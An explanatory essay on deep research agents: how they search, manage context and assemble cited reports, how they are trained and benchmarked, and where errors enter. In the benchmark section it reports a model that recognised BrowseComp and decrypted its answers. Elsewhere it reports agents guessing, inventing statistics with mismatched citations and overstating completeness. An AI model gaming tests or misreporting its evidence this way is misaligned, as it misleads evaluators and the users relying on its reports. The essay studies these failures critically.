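# Deep research agents: how they search and write, how users can control them, and how readers can check their reports

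## What a deep research agent is

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches and reads many sources on its own, and writes a long report with citations. This takes between a few minutes and half an hour, sometimes longer. Google released the first commercial product called "Deep Research" in December 2024. OpenAI, Perplexity, xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all offered similar products by the end of April 2025. People use these agents to analyze competitors, prepare policy briefs, do early due diligence on companies, and decide which car to buy.

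*Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires a deep research agent to reason, adapt its plan, fetch outside data over many rounds, use tools, and end with an analytical report. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that it should do all this "with minimal human supervision". Of these conditions, adaptation most distinguishes the agents from older systems, because what an agent reads in one search changes what it searches for next. *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) describes how Google's agent writes queries, reads the results, looks for gaps in what it has found, and searches again. A run is one execution of the whole process, from the user's request to the finished report.

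### Search engines, retrieval and chatbots with links

A deep research agent reads pages for the user and gives them its conclusions, whereas a search engine returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read. This saves the user hours, but they never see most of the pages behind those conclusions, including the ones the agent opened and did not use.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the older way of combining a language model with outside documents. A model alone answers from what it learned in training, which can be outdated or wrong. In standard RAG, software searches once for passages that match the question, and the model writes its answer from them. That is enough for "when did the town buy its current buses?" It works badly for "which towns of our size have bought electric buses, and what did each pay?", because the software must find the towns before it can look up the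 prices. Some later forms of RAG do search repeatedly, and Huang and colleagues treat them as steps toward deep research, so only standard RAG is clearly distinct from it.

*Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same development as a series of additions. In RAG, the model passively receives documents. "Deep search" lets an agent plan and explore to gather information, and deep research adds analysis and a structured report. Shi and colleagues also describe a stage beyond report-writing agents, the "full-stack AI scientist", which proposes hypotheses and runs experiments to test them. Most products sold as deep research don't do this, although many can run a little code, for instance to draw a chart.

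A deep research agent differs in degree from a chatbot that adds a few links, and the difference is shrinking. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* recommends ordinary search for quick facts and deep research for questions that need many sources combined. But October 2026 entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe ordinary chat doing some of the same things. GPT-6 can start answering while it is still using tools and add findings as they arrive, and the Pro version can run several agents in parallel on parts of a task.

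Some researchers don't distinguish deep research agents from generative search engines. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of how reliably such systems use their sources, puts "generative search engines or deep research agents" into one class and names Bing Copilot and YouChat as commercial examples. An error rate for "deep research" may therefore come from a product's quick search mode, so it is worth checking which mode the auditors ran before applying the figure to a 25-page report.

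### Some vocabulary

A deep research agent reads and writes using a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model cannot open a web page by itself, so it writes a request in a fixed format to search for certain words, fetch an address or run a calculation. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text. This exchange is called a tool call, and a run can involve a great many of them. In *DR Tulu 2*, a 2026 project at the Allen Institute for AI, Chen, Faria and colleagues report that one attempt at a question during training often takes hundreds of searches.

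A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit is called the context window, and developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When Google launched its agent, it advertised a window of one million tokens, very roughly 700,000 English words. A few hundred web pages and long PDFs can overflow even a window of that size, and the system must then select what to keep.

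A claim is one statement in a report that could be true or false by itself. A sentence may contain several claims. For example, "Electric buses cost more to buy but less to run, and most towns recover the difference within ten years" contains at least three. A citation attaches a source to a claim, usually as a link, to show the reader where to find support. The source may not support the claim, so researchers have to measure whether it does.

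Much of that measurement uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare systems. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has over 3,000 expert-level questions with short or multiple-choice answers. OpenAI's agent scored 26.6% on it in February 2025, and Google's scored 46.4% in December 2025. DeepSearchQA, which Google published alongside the later result, is closer to research. It has 900 tasks across 17 fields, and each step of a task depends on the one before. The agent has to find a complete set of answers, whereas most tests require only a single fact. Google's agent scored 66.1% on it.

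Neither test grades a report, because a report has no single right answer to compare it with. Researchers therefore often score reports in bulk with an LLM judge, a language model that grades text against written criteria. In March 2026, for example, Microsoft tested its agent, Researcher, on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge. Researcher scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the benchmark's original paper, according to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's own blog. Microsoft chose the strictest of the three judge models that the paper had tried, which counts in its favour, but the result is only as reliable as GPT-5.2's agreement with a competent human reader. Researcher also uses OpenAI models, so the judge may have been grading the output of a closely related model.

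### From the first products to late 2026

The idea is older than the products. In 2021, OpenAI's research system WebGPT already navigated the web and combined what it found into an answer. Academic prototypes that wrote longer texts followed, including Storm (July 2024), which wrote encyclopedia-style articles.

Google released Deep Research to subscribers on 11 December 2024. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) describes its process, which later products have largely kept. The agent drew up a research plan, a list of steps and sub-questions, which the user revised or approved. The agent then searched for a few minutes, using what it learned to start new searches, and delivered a report with links to its sources.

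OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with an agent that took 5 to 30 minutes per run. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) explains that the company trained the underlying model, a version of o3, on difficult browsing tasks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. Perplexity released its version on 14 February. Willison (2025), an independent software developer who writes about language models, observed that the three products "all do effectively the same thing". They gather text from many websites and use a model with a long context window to turn it into a report. xAI released Grok 3, the model behind its DeepSearch feature, on 17 February, according to United Nations University's *Deep research revolutionizing information synthesis with AI*. Microsoft's Researcher dates from March. Anthropic released a feature called Research on 15 April. Its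 *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) describes the feature as a series of searches that build on each other, across the web and the user's own email and documents.

From 5 November 2025, Google's agent could also read private sources in a user's Gmail, Drive and Chat (*Gemini Deep Research can now connect to your Gmail*, 2025), and in December Google opened the agent to outside developers. In February 2026 OpenAI added connections to other apps and let users restrict a search to chosen websites or interrupt a run. In March Microsoft gave Researcher a second model, which reviews and revises the first one's draft before the user sees it.

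On 21 April 2026, Google split its deep research product for developers into two agents. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) describes a faster agent for someone waiting at a screen and a slower, more thorough one for background work, such as preparing a due diligence report overnight. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT Work and Codex, where it can produce an editable document, slide deck, spreadsheet or small website (*ChatGPT — Release Notes*).

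Besides the commercial products, there are a growing number of open agents, such as Tongyi DeepResearch and Step-DeepResearch. Their developers train the model itself to do research. *SearchArt* (2026) contrasts this with the design it considers more common, in which a general-purpose model follows a workflow written by engineers. The trained models can be small. DR Tulu 2 has about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Chen and colleagues found that it beat the other open research agents, some nearly ten times its size, on nine of ten benchmarks.

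The product names have stayed the same while the models underneath have changed. Google's agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro at launch, on Gemini 3 Pro a year later when developers got access, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro by April 2026. ChatGPT's deep research began with a version of o3 and now uses OpenAI's latest models by default. A finding about "Gemini Deep Research" from the spring of 2025 therefore applies to a system that Google has since replaced more than once. The finding may still hold, but somebody would have to run the test again to know.

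### A town with 40 buses

Suppose an official in a town's transport department has to advise the council on whether to replace the town's 40 diesel buses with electric ones by 2032. The official gives the question to a deep research agent, goes to a meeting, and comes back to a 25-page report with 90 citations. The report recommends replacing the whole fleet by the deadline, on the grounds that savings on fuel and maintenance will cover the higher purchase price.

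Suppose the town has cold winters and steep routes, and the bus depot has a weak connection to the power grid. The official knows this but didn't think to include it in the request. The agent may have drawn most of its evidence from large, flat cities with mild weather, or from companies that sell buses. The official could have shaped the search through the wording of the request, the research plan, or the choice of websites, or by stepping in halfway through the run. Current products offer controls at each of these points.

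However, a control is useful only if it changes the result in the way the user intended, and this is the kind of control the official needs. Excluding the manufacturers' websites helps very little if the report still includes the manufacturers' figures, taken from a trade magazine.

The official could check the report by following its citations. At five minutes each, 90 citations would take seven and a half hours, roughly the working day that the agent was supposed to save. The official would then know only whether each source supports the sentence next to it. The check would not reveal a missing study of winter range, or a savings estimate that depends on an optimistic guess about the price of diesel in 2032. The official needs a legible report, one that lets its intended reader find out with reasonable effort whether the claims and conclusions hold.

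When OpenAI launched its deep research agent, it said that every output would be "fully documented" and easy to verify. In the same announcement, it conceded that the agent could invent facts, might struggle to tell authoritative sources from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. The announcement also includes a sample report that OpenAI chose to show the product at its best, and this report is a good example of the problem.

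Part of the sample request was for the percentage of people in each of 20 countries who want to learn another language. The agent's table gives a figure for every country, but the figures measure different things. The United Kingdom's, about 73%, is the share of people with some interest in learning a language. The United States' figure, 70%, is the share who regret having lost a language they once knew, and Spain's, 88%, is the share who studied one at school. Germany, France and Italy all have the same figure, 86%, which is a European average for agreeing that everyone should speak a foreign language. Each figure may match its source exactly, but the agent treats them all as a single measure of demand when it recommends where to launch a translation app.

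## How the agent searches and decides when to stop

To fill in a table like that one, a deep research agent repeatedly makes a tool call, reads the result and chooses the next call.

*DRNOISE* (2026), a test of how agents cope with misleading evidence, gives the cycle in mathematical form. Let $H_t$ be the history after $t$ searches: the question, the queries so far and the text that came back. The agent's next move $u_t$ is

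$$u_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad u_t \in \mathcal{Q} \cup \{\text{stop}\}$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of possible queries and $\pi$, the policy, gives the probability of each move. A query brings back new text, which joins the history. After "stop", or after the last search that the budget allows, the agent writes its answer from the history it has. Because $\pi$ deals in probabilities, two runs on the same question can take different paths. The user appears in the formula only once, as the author of the question at the start of $H$.

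### Three turns on the bus question

Agents plan their research in different ways. In what Shi and colleagues call parallel planning, the agent splits the question into sub-questions at the start and searches for answers to all of them at once. This is fast, but like standard RAG, it fails when one sub-question depends on the answer to another. In sequential planning, the agent works through the sub-questions in order and writes each one based on the previous answer. In tree-based planning, it follows several lines of inquiry and abandons the weak ones.

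Suppose the agent splits the official's question into purchase price, running costs, charging equipment and the experience of other towns. It starts with running costs and searches for "electric bus total cost of ownership city fleet". The search tool returns ten titles, each with a line or two of text. Opening a page takes a separate tool call, so the agent picks three: a manufacturer's brochure, a study from a large flat city and an article in a trade magazine. It notes each source's figure for savings per bus.

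The magazine article mentions in one sentence that some operators lost range in winter. The agent adds winter range to its plan, searches for "electric bus range cold weather", and opens a page with one northern operator's figures for a single season. In its third turn, it looks for charging costs and reads that upgrading a depot's grid connection can take years. It has no information about this depot's weak connection, so it notes only a general risk. It runs a few more searches on prices and other towns, then stops when every item in the plan has at least one source.

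The winter question came up only because of one sentence in an article the agent happened to open. Some systems look for gaps more deliberately. In LLatrieval, one of the methods Shi and colleagues survey, a model checks whether the documents collected so far support an answer. If they don't, it identifies the missing information and writes a query for it, though this can't fill gaps the model doesn't detect.

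### Keeping the reading within the context window

A long run can fill the context window many times over. According to Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark scores and test settings, Anthropic allowed Claude Opus 5 ten million tokens per question when testing it on hard search questions, fifty times the 200,000 tokens at which the software condensed the history.

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises its work when the window is nearly full and continues from the summary. The summary loses some details, which then can't reach the report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, acknowledges this and describes an alternative for the company's coding agent, Codex. The model keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, and it can search its earlier windows for anything the notes left out. A research agent can do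 something similar with web pages by replacing a page's full text with a pointer, made up of the address and a one-line description, and reopening the page if needed. If the description is poor, the model may not realise later that it needs the page.

A cruder method works surprisingly well. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred model, describes a "discard-all" policy. When the context reaches 95,000 tokens, the software deletes all earlier tool calls and their results, and the model continues the task. Steel.dev lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B at 78.6% on a search benchmark with this policy and at 69.0% with a different way of shrinking the history. Perhaps deleting the history helps by removing wrong leads. That would suit a search for a single fact, where one successful line of search is enough, but it seems less suited to a report, which needs most of what the agent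 has found.

The choice matters less with a larger context window. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 91.2% on the same benchmark when the software condensed its history at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% when it used its full million-token window without condensing.

### Orchestrator and subagents

Another way around the limit is to use several context windows. An orchestrator divides the work among subagents, each of which searches and reads in its own window and sends back only a condensed result. The best-known account of this design is *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which Anthropic published in June 2025 about its Research feature. Willison (2025) had been sceptical of running several agents where one careful prompt might do, but this account changed his mind, and he quotes it at length.

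In Anthropic's system, the orchestrator plans its approach and saves the plan outside its context window, because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five subagents in parallel, giving each an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. The subagents run the loop described above, comparing what they have with what they still need before each tool call. After they report back, a separate agent adds the citations. Running the searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

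Anthropic reported that this arrangement, with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal test. The arrangement did best on broad questions. For example, when asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the orchestrator found the answer by splitting the task among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

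A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the multi-agent system about 15 times as many, which makes the 90.2% figure hard to interpret. In a separate analysis of a search benchmark, Anthropic found that the number of tokens, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95% of the variance in performance, and that the number of tokens alone explained 80%. The multi-agent system should therefore score higher even if dividing the work adds nothing, because it uses nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Separating the two effects would require letting the single agent use the same number of tokens.

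Later models gain less from working with other agents, at least on questions with one answer. R&D World (2026) tabulates Anthropic's own figures for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% with several agents, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 84.3% to 88.5%. These are small gains near the top of the scale, though Mythos 5's gain removes more than two-fifths of its remaining errors.

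In Anthropic's early versions of this design, agents started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with updates. The company fixed much of this by rewriting the instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) later found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and response, and struggle when they have to deal with each other as equals. An orchestrator can treat its subagents as tools, but the subagents don't see what the others have read. If one of them learns that buses in cold towns need extra charging at midday, the one pricing the depot's grid connection won't know unless the orchestrator notices and passes it on.

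### Training a model to search

A general-purpose model can run the loop from instructions alone. Developers can instead train the model by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for its first agent. They need a set of questions, a verifier that checks answers, and something to search. The model attempts each question many times, and when the verifier accepts an answer, training makes the steps that led to it more likely. Developers therefore don't have to specify what a good query looks like. Shi and colleagues describe a query planner that was rewarded only when the documents it found enabled a language model to answer correctly.

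Training an agent on the live web is slow and expensive because one attempt can take hundreds of searches. For DR Tulu 2, Chen and colleagues built a local collection of pages and trained agents on that instead. This cut the cost of searches from $4,548 to $17.52 and the waiting time per attempt from 186 seconds to less than one, and the agents did as well on the live web as agents trained there. The team also found that training with a weaker search tool made the agent more persistent and more accurate on the live web, presumably because it often had to try again during training.

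All this depends on the verifier, and short answers are much easier to verify than reports. If the right answer is "1988 to 1996", a judge model only has to check whether "1988-96" means the same thing. For a report, developers can give an LLM judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good report should meet. *DRACO* (2026), the benchmark that Microsoft used for Researcher, has rubrics for each task covering accuracy, completeness, presentation and citations. But Steel.dev warns that DRACO scores from different judge models aren't comparable. The problem is worse in training, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, such as length or a confident tone.

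Rewarding short answers also encourages guessing, because a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct answer backed by evidence. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write documentation, cites an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of attempts. In *CMASS* (2026), a set of 423 search questions over 553 million documents, high accuracy also coincided with gaps in the evidence that the agents had collected. Missing evidence may not matter to someone who wants the answer to a quiz question, but it harms a report, which is supposed to show its evidence.

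### Finding a fact and covering a subject

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that an agent has to find by working through several layers of clues. In one, the agent has to identify a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, has a backstory involving selfless ascetics, and had a television show that ran for fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man. OpenAI's original deep research agent got 51.5% of the questions right, according to Wizwand's *Information-seeking on BrowseComp*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

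Some of that progress may come from leaked answers, which agents can find in papers and blog posts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) also reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. BrowseComp-Plus, a successor, prevents models from finding leaked answers on the web by having them all search the same 100,195 documents for the answers to 830 of the questions. Still, a rise from half to nine-tenths is too large for leaks alone to explain, and current agents are clearly good at finding obscure facts.

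They are less good at finding everything, which is what Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) created DeepSearchQA to test. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, ran both benchmarks while varying how many turns the model could take. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* and OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* include these results for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search engine:

| Most turns allowed | BrowseComp, correct answers | DeepSearchQA, complete lists |
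|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 64.7% |
| 25 | 89.0% | 76.5% |

The model saw only excerpts from search results, not whole pages, so its scores are lower than a full product would get. The gain from extra turns is more informative than the scores themselves. Going from 5 turns to 25 added 22 points on single facts but only 12 on complete lists. Part of this gap comes from strict marking, since a list with one item missing scores zero. The tasks also differ because an agent can check a single answer against the clues, but has no such test for whether a list is complete. For example, if its candidate answer is Plastic Man, it can check the clues about the ascetics and the number of episodes, and stop if they all fit.

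*MExAS* (Wolfson, November 2026) tested agents on exhaustive search in ten document collections, including legal and medical ones, where a single missed case or treatment can matter. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 of 64.4%, a score that combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of all correct items that the agent returned. Agents running in Codex rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection.

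Search appears to be more of a bottleneck than reasoning. In *CMASS*, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 34 questions while using the search tool, but answered 32 of them correctly when the researchers gave it the evidence. A better search tool could therefore help, but users can't supply evidence they don't know exists. The official's question is even harder than a list question because there is no reference list of everything relevant to electric buses in a cold, hilly town, so nobody can compute what share of it the agent found.

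### Choices the agent makes alone

During a run, the agent keeps making small decisions that a user would notice only by watching closely, such as how to word its queries. In one of OpenRouter's sample runs, the agent was asked which universities appeared in three different 2021 rankings. It never searched separately for one of the rankings, the top ten in the United States. It answered "Harvard University and Yale University" and missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford. It gave its confidence as 55%, but a user couldn't tell from that number that a query was missing.

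The agent also decides which results to open, so a better ranking won't help much if it doesn't open the best one. Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, moved the page with the answer to the top of the search results for two open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, but the models often didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context helped far more, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage.

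*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested when agents stop searching by giving them a deliberately broken search tool. Each agent had eight actions to answer a question that required two facts, and the tool returned paragraphs about other topics. The agents judged these results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When the software forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

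When the team told small models their budget, the models kept working until it ran out. Doubling the budget led them to make about twice as many tool calls, with no better results. Adding a stopping rule to the instructions worked partly at best. The team got every model to stop based on the evidence only by having the software remove every action except "finish" after five useless results. Stronger models may have less of this problem, since most of the detailed tests used models far smaller than those in commercial products, and Claude Sonnet 5 did partly stop based on the evidence without help.

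Other agents stop too early. *HALT* (2026) found that a small search agent quit before its evidence covered the question in 51% to 79% of cases, depending on the set of questions. In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents shopped on a website that steered them toward particular products. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times on the hard version, each time buying an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results when the best one was on a later page. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that settled on the first explanation that looked defensible and wrote their report after a single shallow pass. Stopping too late and stopping too early can both happen because the agent responds to something other than the state of the evidence, such as the deadline or the first acceptable result.

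Even an agent that judged the evidence perfectly would need to know what the report is for to decide when to stop searching. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-searching as further search that uses resources out of proportion to the gain in correctness, and points out that no general threshold exists. A casual question deserves a quick answer, while legal research may require an exhaustive search. An official who wants a first impression of electric buses could type the same request as one who has to defend a 40-bus purchase to the council. Unless the request or the settings distinguish them, the agent has no reason to search longer for the second official.

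## How notes become a report, and where errors enter

When a deep research agent stops searching, it has far more text than it can put into a report. *WebWeaver*, an open system from Alibaba, often reads more than 100 web pages for one question (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025). Language models rewrite this material several times before it reaches the user, and each rewrite can change a figure's meaning or drop its source.

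### From pages to paragraphs

WebWeaver divides the work between a planner and a writer. For each page the planner opens, a language model produces a short summary and quotes and figures from the page. The summary goes into the planner's context window, while the quotes and figures go into a store outside it, each with an ID. The planner drafts an outline early, searches for material on the thin parts, and revises the outline as it learns more. Under each heading, it lists the IDs of the evidence for that section.

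The writer then works on one section at a time. It fetches the evidence for that section, drafts the text, and removes the evidence from its context window before moving on. Li and colleagues chose this arrangement because a model given all the evidence at once tends to overlook details and mix up material from different sections.

Other systems order the steps differently. *DeepSurvey* (2026) assigns papers to sections, drafts the subsections, then merges them into sections. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) alternates between drafting and revising the outline, because some gaps in an argument become visible only during writing.

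An agent can add citations as it writes or after the draft is finished. Citing during writing takes a single pass, and developers can restrict what the writer cites. In *SearchOS-V1* (2026), the tool for writing a section requires a list of evidence IDs. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) instructs the writer to cite only the evidence supplied, and to write cautiously where the outline calls for something the evidence doesn't cover. Anthropic's citation agent starts from a finished report. According to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, it goes through the report and the source documents to find where each citation belongs. Because the sentences are already written, the agent may settle for a source that only seems to fit.

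*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model. On a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing scored 94% for correctness but supplied only 27% of the citations that the dataset called for. Citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and supplied 74% of the citations. Across all four datasets, human reviewers found every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. Today's much larger models may behave differently, but the trade-off is plausible, since a model that cites only when its confidence is high will leave more sentences without a source.

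### What one citation can back

When an agent copies or rephrases a figure from one page, one link is enough, provided the new sentence keeps the conditions the page attached to the figure. An agent can also combine figures from several pages, as in "savings in three cities ranged from $12,000 to $25,000 per bus". If each city's figure comes from a different page, this sentence needs all three links.

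An agent can also infer something that none of its sources states. For example, it may conclude that fuel savings will cover the purchase price of the town's buses. Links can support the premises, such as the price of a bus and the saving per kilometre, but the reader also needs to see the calculation and its assumptions. A report's recommendation is nearly always an inference, so links help the council least in checking the part it will act on.

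Suppose the study from the large flat city contains this sentence: "On flat routes in mild weather, each electric bus saved $20,000 a year in fuel and maintenance, before the cost of chargers." It might pass through the agent like this:

- Note on the page: "Electric buses saved $20,000 each per year in fuel and maintenance (city study)."
- A subagent's findings on running costs: "Operators typically save about $20,000 per bus per year (city study)."
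- Final report: "Replacing all 40 buses would save the town about $800,000 a year."

The note leaves out the flat routes, the mild weather and the chargers. The subagent then applies one city's result to operators in general. The orchestrator multiplies correctly but drops the citation, so the official can't trace the figure to the conditions that would have made it doubtful. Adding a link to the city study would make the last sentence look better supported, but it would be no more accurate for a cold, hilly town.

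### Testing each agent against its own inputs

The usual test of a report compares each sentence with the pages it cites. This can show that the sentence about $800,000 has no support, but not which step introduced the error. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) developed a test that identifies the step. They applied it to NVIDIA's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which were the top three open-source agents on DeepResearch Bench, a leading benchmark, in May 2026. In all three, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the chapters.

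The test takes one sentence that an agent wrote, together with everything that the agent received. GPT-5 mini, as the LLM judge, then works through these steps:

1. It copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It sets aside the passages that have no citation of their own. If the sentence now lacks support, the error is uncited input reliance.
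3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these no longer support the whole sentence, the error is insufficient citations.

In one case of insufficient citations, a researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The cited press release gave the $1 billion figure, but the percentage came from documents the researcher didn't cite. When an agent copies an excerpt word for word, the judge checks only whether the excerpt is missing context it needs from the original page.

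Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each task. These are the shares with a mistake:

| What the agent wrote | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
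| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents rarely made errors when working from a single page, but often did when they had to combine several. Part of the difference comes from the models. AI-Q used GPT-5.2 as the orchestrator and a much smaller model, Nemotron Nano 30B, as the researcher, while TrajectoryKit used the small gpt-oss-20b for everything. Hirsch and colleagues think model strength explains most of the pattern in the kinds of error, though they didn't test this by swapping models. Model strength can't fully explain the error rates, because GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in MS-Agent, had the lowest rate in the table, and it had the easiest job.

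Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher and 31% of those by its orchestrator, whose mistakes were mostly mishandled citations. In MS-Agent, hallucinations made up 92% of the researcher's sampled mistakes and none of the orchestrator's.

### Tracing the errors in the final report

Many sentences in a researcher agent's notes never reach the report. To trace the errors that do, the team started with sentences in the report that needed a citation but had none that supported them. For each one, they checked the orchestrator first. If it had made no mistake, they followed the passages that supported the sentence back to the agent that wrote them and checked that agent, repeating this until they found a mistake or reached a web page.

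AI-Q supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of AI-Q's errors, 52.6% of MS-Agent's and all of TrajectoryKit's. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were hallucinations, and most of the rest were citation problems. Hallucinations made up 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors. Often, it invented a precise statistic and linked to a source that didn't contain it. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the ID of an internal note, which readers can't open.

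The 84.7% is easy to misread because the tracing starts at the end of the chain and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation for it, the method counts only the orchestrator's mistake. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in seven out of ten sentences, so it may have contributed to more errors than its 14.8% share suggests.

Errors made during search can also reach the final report with citations that appear to support them. In one AI-Q run, a search tool's summary stated that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into joint databases, although none of the summarised pages contained this claim. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the summary's links. The orchestrator shortened the claim accurately and kept the links, so the final sentence cited three real articles that didn't support it.

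Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. The first gave the orchestrator excerpts from the cited pages instead of the researchers' notes. The second gave it one more instruction: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the excerpts and to 69.6% with the instruction. The share of citations relevant to their sentences rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the excerpts and to 91.0% with the instruction. Scores for overall report quality barely changed.

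These changes are easy to make, and using excerpts makes particular sense because it skips the least reliable step. The five-point gain is uncertain, however, because the standard errors are three to four points. The instruction also shifted some errors to other types. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation problems as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, so incomplete citations or reliance on uncited notes must have made up a larger share.

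To check the judge, two graduate students labelled each of 50 AI-Q sentences by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The judge's labels matched the human labels 76% of the time. The humans also disagreed with each other fairly often. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.71 between the two annotators and 0.62 between the judge and the settled labels. Because the judge and the humans disagreed on about one label in four, the large contrasts in the table are believable, but a difference of a few points means little.

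The study covers only 20 runs per system, all on English questions. It includes only systems whose inner workings are open, because the method needs a record of what each agent received and the makers of commercial agents don't publish one. Such records are scarce even in open research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

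The local test also assumes that each agent's inputs are faithful to their sources. Tracing partly makes up for this by testing the earlier agents too, but it ends at the web page, so a claim copied accurately from a false page counts as correct.

The study's method would probably miss some of the errors in the bus example too. Under the judge's instructions, a sentence counts as fully supported when "most information in the statement" has support, so a note that drops "in mild weather" could pass. The instructions also don't require a citation for reasoning from earlier information, which might exempt the $800,000. The study leaves out tables, where a report on buses would put most of its prices.

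### Other ways to locate a failure

*Explore Before Committing* (2026) works in the opposite direction and assigns each failed run to the earliest stage from which the agent could no longer recover. On BrowseComp, the test of obscure facts, about 78% of failures came from choosing a bad search direction. On GAIA, a set of multi-step questions for assistants with tools, only about 6% did, and most failures came later, during synthesis. This method and the tracing by Hirsch and colleagues could assign the same failure to different stages, so neither 78% nor 84.7% is a general measure of where research goes wrong.

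The errors in a report also depend on the agent's design. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 look for failures in 100 runs of each of two open systems. Open Deep Research, which also ran on GPT-5, drifted from the user's goal or instructions in 51 runs and added material that its sources didn't support in 25. Step-DeepResearch, running on Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in only 7 runs but added unsupported material in 80, often to fill a part of the report for which it had found no evidence. A citation test might miss drift, because a report can be well sourced and still answer the wrong question.

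Commercial agents are harder to examine because their full records are private. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, worked from what the web interfaces displayed during a run. They tested six agents, including those of Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, on 100 questions that other agents had already struggled with. Between 22% and 32% of the claims the agents made during a run or in their reports were invented or cited the wrong source. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, and the products have changed models since the paper first appeared in January 2026.

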